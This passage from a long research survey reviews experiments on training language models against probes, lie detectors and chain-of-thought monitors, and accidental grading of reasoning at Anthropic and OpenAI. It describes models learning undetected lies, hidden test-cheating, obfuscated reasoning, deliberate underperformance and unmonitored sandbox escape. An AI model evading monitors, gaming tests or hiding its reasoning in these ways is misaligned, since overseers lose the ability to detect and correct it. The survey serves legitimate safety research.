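| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with probes made the model less toxic and left the probes usable. Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more but damaged the probes more, even though the probes played no part in that training. A monitor can therefore lose accuracy without anyone optimising against it.

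Fine-tuning through the probe gave a less favourable result, though the damage was small. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without it, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of all texts while mostly preserving their order. AUC depends only on the order, so such a shift barely changes it. But an alarm with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic replies until someone lowered the threshold.

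The researchers suggest that DPO preserved the probes because the model still had to distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. Another, simpler explanation for the lack of evasion is that the probe scored the model's replies before DPO began, so later changes to the model's activations could not improve those scores. This doesn't explain why the text classifier did more damage, since its scores were also fixed in advance.

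The evidence is limited. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, whereas the main reason to train on a probe is to correct behaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

In an earlier experiment, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to detect signs of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) inside the reward model, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. These models could not directly change the activations that the probe read, because those activations belonged to the reward model.

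### Lie detectors for labellers

People who compare answers for preference training can't always check the facts, so they may prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when these labellers get a lie detector.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each one gives the model some facts and a question, and includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one for comparison. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the facts in the conversation.

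The researchers used 5% of the data to train the detector, a simple classifier on activations from the middle of the network. A program then played the labellers and ranked the remaining pairs. It valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and turned these values into choices with the standard formula for preferences. It therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth with probability

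$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73.$$

A model that lied indiscriminately would do badly under these values. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie is worth $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ on average, which is less than telling the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. At $t = 0.7$ it is worth −0.1. However, a model that tells only the lies the detector misses gets 2 every time, so the outcome depends on whether training finds those lies.

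When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, it lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed almost all of these lies. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were lies. GPT-4o labelled which answers were deceptive, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

The choice of threshold can determine which of these outcomes occurs. Allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%. False alarms cost money because an expert has to review them, so a company has a reason to choose the lower false-alarm rate even though it is more dangerous.

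DPO was much safer than GRPO, with lies in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas GRPO scores new answers that the model writes during training, so the model has far more chances to find lies the detector misses. Lying under DPO rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the labellers preferred lies.

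The penalty for drifting from the original model also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models use ever weaker penalties, so this safeguard may not be practical for the largest models.

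The effect of scale is also unclear. Detectors become more accurate on larger models, but larger reward models probably need fewer examples to learn which lies the detectors miss. Consistent with this, giving GRPO a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend.

The experiment is a harsh test because the labellers preferred undetected lies, so honesty was never the best strategy. It is also lenient, because earlier training had already made the language model mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms that explore less, a strong penalty for drift, and a separate monitor not used in training.

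### A reward from a frozen copy

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has tried to make a language model hallucinate less by rewarding it with probes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe a system built on Gemma-3-12B. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe finds the individual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
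2. The system shows the model each suspicious claim and asks it to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the result.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check claims and revisions, creating training data for the probes. Using it to supply the rewards would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

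The probes that supply the reward read a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the trained model has written. If $\theta_0$ stands for the frozen weights, the probe's contribution to the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = g\bigl(h_{\theta_0}(x, y)\bigr),$$

where $h_{\theta_0}$ gives the frozen copy's activations and $g$ is the probe. The weights in training don't appear in this formula. They can affect the reward only by changing the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses the same arrangement to train a generator of practice problems, gives this as the reason why a model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

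Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this reduction comes from the surrounding system. Inserting revisions into the answer as the model writes it reduces hallucinations in the rest of the answer, which accounts for 35 points. The corrections made by the revisions themselves account for another 13. Only 10 points come from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Reaching 58% also requires sampling 32 revisions of each claim and using the probes to choose among them. With the same detection system and inserted revisions, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without training.

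The checks on the trained model were encouraging. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. In 50.9% of comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, although the researchers tested this in only one run. The detection probes, running on the trained model, caught 61% of hallucinations when no revisions went into the text, and 88% of their alarms were correct.

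This is the best of the four outcomes, since behaviour improved modestly and the monitors still work. Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and measured the final hallucination rate, so its mistakes could affect both. The researchers checked its judgements by hand to reduce this risk. They say more optimisation might still teach the model to evade the probes.

Freezing the copy can't fully solve the problem, because a model can still write text that misleads the probe. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and their models still learned to tell lies it missed. The incentives probably explain much of the difference in results. Cundy and Gleave's labellers valued an undetected lie above the truth, whereas Goodfire's reward favoured a false correction over a true one only if the probe made a mistake.

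### Changing what the data teaches

A penalty on a probe's score pushes a model to lower that score. Other methods use interpretability tools to change what the model needs to learn, so that training puts less pressure on it to acquire the unwanted trait.

Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. With the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead deletes the concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without it.

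Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain steering and several related methods with one formula. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has a known best solution, in which each answer's original probability $\pi_0$ gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward is a sum of separate concepts, the new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to

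$$\pi_0(y)\; c_1(y)^{1/\beta}\; c_2(y)^{1/\beta} \cdots$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly the answer expresses concept $i$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. Stopping the model from learning a concept requires something other than its weights to supply that concept's factor during training.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers contain flattery, while 80% of the answers in its training data do. To match the data, the odds of flattery have to rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If steering supplies this whole factor during training, training does not change the weights to increase flattery, and the rate returns to 20% once the steering stops. If steering supplies only a factor of 4, training supplies the other factor of 4, and the model flatters in half of its answers once the steering stops.

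A temporary instruction can have the same effect. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to show the unwanted trait during training, so that it connects the trait with the instruction, and then drop the instruction. Developers can also delete the text that teaches the trait, or subtract a probe's score from the reward. Subtracting the score is an ordinary monitor penalty, with the usual risk that the model learns to evade the probe.

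Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They altered 5% of its training data to teach it traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering, inoculation prompts and reward subtraction all reduced the traits substantially. Deleting individual words worked less well for traits like overconfidence, which affect the whole answer. In a second test, on formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, deleting words was among the best methods because those habits show up in particular places.

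These methods also require someone to know what to remove. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, to compare preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. The features that distinguished the preferred answers across the dataset predicted well how training then changed the model ($R^2 = 0.9$). The analysis also showed that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on a safety test after training on the data.

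Goodfire relies on a similar principle, which its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls "not fighting backprop". The essay's example is a model that learns mathematics from examples written in pirate language. Deleting the pirate direction from each gradient update fails, because training still rewards pirate language and the model learns another way to produce it. According to the essay, naive training through a probe also fails.

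Removing the reason to learn a behaviour doesn't always work either. *Steering RL Training* tested inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning on a coding task with a loophole. The prompts gave modest protection on average, but results varied widely between runs, and some models still learned to cheat almost all the time.

### Penalising visible intent to cheat

A chain of thought is easier to monitor than activations because people can read it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the tests succeed without writing the required program. A monitor looked for signs of cheating in the model's reasoning, and the training penalised the model when the monitor found any. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

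This is obfuscation as defined in the table. It also makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring by everyone else, including people who would have used it only to check the finished model.

Josh Levy, a commenter on the paper, objects that the experiment made obfuscation unusually easy. The monitor was given the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could keep cheating in the code and change only what it wrote about its plans. If the monitor had been given both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. The OpenAI team left the actions out on purpose to isolate the effect on the reasoning, and acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally be given everything.

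An experiment by Anthropic gives Levy's objection some support. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code from monitors. When training used either a monitor that saw only the code or one that read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to get flaws past the monitor. When training used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped it do so. The test was demanding because the model was trying to deceive the monitors, but it covered only one model and one kind of task.

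Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to predict when training on reasoning is harmful. They split the reward into one part for the final output and another for the chain of thought. Their framework predicts harm when the two parts conflict, no harm when they are unrelated, and an improvement when optimising one helps the other. The parts conflicted in Baker and colleagues' experiment because the output reward favoured cheating and the reasoning penalty punished mentioning it, so the best way to satisfy both was to cheat without mentioning it. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards do make reasoning less informative, and that models have difficulty optimising them.

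### When training on outputs changes the reasoning

After its experiment, OpenAI proposed leaving the reasoning alone and training only against monitors that see the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks et al., ICLR 2026) showed that this doesn't fully protect the reasoning, and identified two mechanisms by which such training can still obfuscate it.

Through generalisation, a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may also begin to write harmless-looking reasoning, because the same network writes both.

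Training against an output monitor can also change the chain of thought because each word depends on the words before it, so innocuous reasoning can make an innocuous answer more likely. Suppose a model openly discusses cheating in half of its chains of thought, and the monitor passes 40% of the answers that follow open reasoning and 80% of those that follow bland reasoning. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a fail gets 0, the average reward is 0.6. Open reasoning then receives 0.2 less than average and bland reasoning 0.2 more, so reinforcement learning makes bland reasoning more common even though the monitor reads only the answers.

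The researchers developed two mitigations for these mechanisms. Compared with regular training, the mitigations improved the combination of task performance and informative reasoning, without sacrificing one for the other. Generalisation depends on shared weights, so using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer should limit it. The other mechanism depends on the output reward reinforcing earlier words, so it should weaken if the output penalty applies only to the words of the answer.

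A developer can therefore obscure a model's reasoning without showing that reasoning to a grader. According to records from production training, some companies have also shown reasoning to graders by accident.

### Gradient, reward and access to the live model

These experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied several of the design choices within one set-up. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests with its own. They repeated each version ten times and could check independently whether a solution was correct. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors read either its activations or its answers.

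| Experiment | What the monitor read | How its verdict entered training |
|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | Activations of the untrained model | Ranking of answers before training |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | Activations of the model in training | Gradient through the probe |
| Cundy and Gleave | Activations of the original model | Ranking of answers before training |
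| Prasad and colleagues | Activations of a frozen copy | Reward |
| Baker and colleagues | Written reasoning | Penalty in the reward |
| Wong and colleagues | Activations of the model in training, or its answers | Penalty in the reward, or removal of flagged answers |

Wong and colleagues and several earlier teams found that models can learn to evade activation monitors from rewards alone, so blocking the gradient through a probe is not enough to protect it. Letting the gradient through does not always ruin a probe, as the small losses in the toxicity study show, but that study fine-tuned on only 10,000 examples, so it is weak evidence about longer training.

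Goodfire froze the model that the probe reads, but researchers more often freeze only the probe and let it read the model in training, whose activations keep changing. They can also retrain the probe regularly during training so that it keeps up. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the programming study, worries that regular retraining would teach models to represent things in ways that no probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably still fit a new one.

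The toxicity study supports the last point, and so does work on probes that failed for other reasons. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which deception probes fell to an average AUC of 0.376, worse than guessing, on new kinds of data after reinforcement learning that never used the probes. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only to situations where the model answered honestly scored near zero on deceptive answers, ranking true and false the wrong way round. Probes fitted to both honest and deceptive situations scored 1.0. The information was still in the activations, but recovering it required examples of deception with known answers.

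### Accuracy and strength of pressure

Wong and colleagues first penalised every answer that a probe or a language-model judge flagged as cheating. Most runs learned to cheat anyway. For comparison, they simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. The simulated monitors did as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate.

Random errors leave a model nothing to exploit, so its best strategy depends only on the averages. A solution that passes the tests earns 3, code that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

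$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and gets flagged by mistake 10% of the time, so it earns

$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honesty is therefore the better strategy, but by the same arithmetic, cheating becomes better when the monitor's accuracy falls below 82.5%. A model trained against a real monitor can shift towards the kinds of answer the monitor gets wrong, so accuracy measured before training is no longer relevant. This matches the theory of selection on a proxy, in which errors that are independent of the behaviour do much less harm than errors that depend on it.

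*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes another way accuracy can mislead. A probe may classify held-out examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost nothing to learn from.

Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's strength by its size relative to the rest of the reward early in training. Weak or infrequent penalties did not prevent cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often, but put more pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor instead of doing the task. In the most extreme version, which used a double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with models that hardly ever solved a problem.

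Another option is screening, which drops flagged answers from training without penalising them. With probes, screening left the monitor's readings intact, although some runs still cheated in ways the probe had never recognised. With judges, it brought no benefit. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier version of the project with three runs per method, found that even with a perfect monitor, screening left slightly more cheating (0.9%) than a penalty did (about 0%). Dropping the successful cheats did not discourage related habits, such as redefining the tests in solutions that were correct anyway.

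The earlier version also reported that a probe penalty eliminated cheating in all three runs. That probe had learned from examples of this particular loophole, whereas the probes that later failed had learned from other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the same task, it again suppressed cheating. But a developer can collect such examples only after discovering the loophole, and closing the loophole may then be simpler.

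Using easier problems, which made honest work more rewarding, also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. The researchers then combined easier problems and more sensitive monitors with either a more capable judge or screening by a probe, and tested both combinations on two other tasks. In one, the model wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The improved judge reduced the rate of invention by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9, because it recognised only about 30% of the inventions that appeared during training.

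Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep a separate monitor out of training also has limits. In three of the programming runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, from different companies and with no role in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that all four may have been too weak or poorly prompted. But the result means that a held-out monitor should differ from the training monitor in more than the company that made it. Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and slower, more powerful ones of a different kind for the final test, but acknowledges that this is untested.

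## Records from production training

The public record on models trained for release is much smaller than the experimental literature. Almost all of it concerns the chain of thought, and much of it describes mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that graders had access to the reasoning of some of their released models during training.

No developer appears to have disclosed training a released model on feature attributions or probe scores. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, where it says it does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations. It lists two exceptions, both involving chains of thought.

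In reinforcement learning, an ordinary program or another language model may grade the model's attempts. The transcript of each attempt contains both the reasoning and the answer, so a developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative has to remove it before grading. If someone forgets this step when setting up a training task, the model may get a higher score by tailoring its reasoning to the grader. OpenAI knew of this danger from Baker and colleagues' coding experiment, which it summarised in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

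### Three episodes at Anthropic

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes three episodes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was visible to the training oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped clarify what happened, and Anthropic reported it in a pilot risk report.

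The second was a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end, when training may have a particularly strong influence on the finished model. Anthropic noticed the error and disclosed it in the system card, the safety document published with the model.

The third error was much larger. In the training of Mythos Preview, reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward came from a preference model that read the reasoning along with the answer. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The passage disclosing the error does not explain how Anthropic found it, but Redwood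 points out that it went unnoticed through the training of several models.

Redwood thinks someone could have found the error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of examples contain reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of samples. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests automatically changing the reasoning in a transcript, leaving everything else the same, and testing whether the reward changes.

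### Did the exposure change the reasoning?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down, but considers some effect plausible.

In one of its tests, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems as well as before, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model is instructed to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which is still low.

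Neither test can isolate the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise by itself. Opus 4.6, one of the models in the comparison, was also trained with the same error. A proper test would require training a second copy of Mythos Preview in the same way but with the reasoning hidden from the reward code, which would be extremely expensive.

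A commenter on Redwood's post suggested an easier comparison. Because the error affected office tasks but not software engineering, researchers could check whether the model controls its reasoning better in the areas where graders had access to that reasoning. A difference would be informative, although the areas also differ in other ways. The absence of one would be weaker evidence, because training on one kind of task can affect behaviour on others.

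The reasoning also came under pressure in ways unrelated to the error. Anthropic starts each model's training partly with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones, and some of the early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The second exception also applies here, because filters with access to the reasoning selected some of these transcripts. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes reasoning-like text in its answers, where graders are supposed to see it, and habits learned there may carry over to the chain of thought.

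Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training. He thinks the model's failure to distinguish clearly between its reasoning and its answer mattered more than the accidents, which he does not think were the main cause.

### Monitors that Anthropic keeps out of training

Anthropic uses monitors during training, but not as a source of reward. When a monitor detects a problem, the company looks for the cause, builds a small test that reproduces the problem, and uses the test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a source separate from both the monitors and the test. The original monitors and audits remain held-out checks, although their findings still influence training indirectly.

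Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor detects reward hacks when transcripts are rewritten to evade it. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to classify them as severe. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of five rewrites each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for severe.

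Anthropic considers the longer version unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. But the result is a good reason not to start, since reinforcement learning involves far more than 50 attempts.

### OpenAI's investigation

In a post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect when graders had access to that reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's report.

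The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- **Rewards.** It compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. Access had no easily measured effect.
- **Monitorability.** It tracked an existing score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
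- **Deliberate exposure.** It ran separate experiments in which graders did reward or penalise properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Various amounts of training failed to change these properties. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people can monitor these models. The rerun is the most valuable evidence because it is the closest thing in the public record to the missing second copy. But it covers the Instant model, and how much its result tells us depends on how informative the monitorability score is.

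### A rare change that an average could miss

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. The remaining concern is that something rare but important could disappear from the reasoning without changing an average score.

Suppose the model mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power for itself in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning this goal without losing it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change. The comparison of graders would probably miss it too, since they would disagree in only one case in a thousand.

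These cases would make up $1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$ of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which seems to be a mistake.) Even this small share could amount to a lot of training, because frontier training runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that this run may have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015% would be 150 million. That could be more training than in most published experiments on how quickly reasoning becomes misleading. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

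The comparison of graders could also miss a small effect. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If a small prompt change alone causes disagreement in, say, 3% of cases, access to the reasoning could still change the score in 1%.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also revised the report to answer most of the questions Redwood considered important. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate exposure partly answer the argument about scale by showing that some properties of reasoning withstand this amount of pressure. Redwood accepts this for the properties OpenAI tested, but suspects that rare admissions of bad intentions may be easier to train away than a confident tone. It would like OpenAI to run the same experiments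 on such admissions.

Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. Even if it did, monitoring would probably still work when the model tried to do damage, because the model would have to plan the damage in its reasoning. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which developers need to decide whether to trust it and whether to train later models on its outputs.

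How convincing this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI, which chose the measures, ran them and decided which details to publish. Redwood says the evidence looks very reasonable if the undisclosed details are favourable, but would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had selected its results to reassure people.

The small exposure also limits conclusions about training on reasoning in general. Only 1.5% of trajectories were exposed, and the grader largely ignored the reasoning, so the lack of visible damage doesn't show that rewarding good-looking reasoning throughout training is safe.

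### Models that became harder to monitor anyway

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and considers it better aligned than Sol overall.

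In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's results from a test of how well models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than direct pressure on the reasoning or changes to the architecture. Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline but doubts that it explains everything. The decline is well outside the earlier trend and is concentrated in tests where honest reasoning would count against the model, such as tests involving destructive actions. He mentions other possible causes, including training data that discuss how companies monitor reasoning, and recurrent depth,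 a design that lets a model do more computation without writing anything down. OpenAI says that Astra's use of this design had little effect.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this disagreement, because Astra differs from Sol in all these respects at once. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which control over reasoning increased during the reinforcement learning of Astra-class models, and models trained on a more controllable model's reasoning became more controllable themselves. The paper's own models became less monitorable after training on a seemingly harmless persona, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything.

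The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees a broader trend towards models that are harder to monitor. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI systems could erode. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

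The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. When AISI tested Astra in September, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

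AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they measure what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

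### Recommendations and disclosure

In its *Issue Brief* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommended that developers publish standard tests of monitorability and treat the results as a safety consideration when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also recommended that, other things being equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought.

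The forum allows for exceptions. It says that future research might justify process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and could improve safety, even though training the reasoning directly weakens monitoring. It also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because public attention would give companies a reason to sanitise the text.

Anthropic was already trying to avoid training on reasoning when it made its technical errors, so a norm against the practice would not by itself have prevented them. Preventing such errors takes routine checks, like the ones Redwood proposes and the scanner OpenAI built. Outsiders also need a way to find out whether the checks work.

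Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. At least one company had reported on each, but no company had reported on all five. Most of the results came from the companies' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

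None of the five indicators directly measures how much graders saw of a model's reasoning during training. An error like Anthropic's would appear in them only if it had changed the model's reasoning enough to affect a score. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies, who could in principle also inspect the training process.

They also hope that disclosure will give companies a reason to preserve monitorability, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's report on Astra drew considerable public criticism, yet the company had released the model knowing it was harder to monitor.

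## The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In experiments on today's models, training on a monitor has sometimes corrected the model and sometimes taught it to evade the monitor. These experiments can't cover the case that worries people most, a future model capable enough to do serious harm and to hide that it intends to. Whether developers should let interpretability tools influence the training of such models is still mostly a matter of argument.

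### The case for a ban

The argument has four premises:

1. An interpretability tool detects only some forms of a fault. A lie detector, for example, catches some kinds of lie and misses others.
2. Training a model to satisfy the tool rewards it for removing the fault, but also for hiding the fault from the tool.
3. The hidden forms survive the training.
4. The tool therefore loses its value as a check, and developers can no longer tell whether the fault is gone.

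Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on what a tool reveals about that process.

Mowshowitz was responding to Baker and colleagues' coding experiment, in which a model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Early in training, penalizing visible cheating produced a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without the penalty. The hidden cheating appeared later. Mowshowitz's explanation is that not cheating is an easier way to avoid the penalty than fooling the monitor, so a model learns not to cheat under light pressure and learns to fool the monitor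 only when the pressure is heavy.

### Whether outputs are any different

Neel Nanda objects that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him describing the current convention, in which developers may train on behaviour, should not train on the chain of thought, and mostly ignore the internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat the three differently, and thinks the right approach depends on facts nobody has established yet. Internals could also help developers specify things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

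The first three premises also apply to outputs. People who grade answers miss some faults, and training on their grades rewards answers that merely look good. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepts this and opposes RLHF for the same reason. Anyone who wants to ban training on interpretability tools but allow RLHF needs to explain why the two should be treated differently.

Bronson Schoen offers an explanation in a reply to Nanda. Activations produce the reasoning, which leads to the output. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning and then the activations, but one who trains on activations has no earlier stage to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the activations may only have become harder to read.

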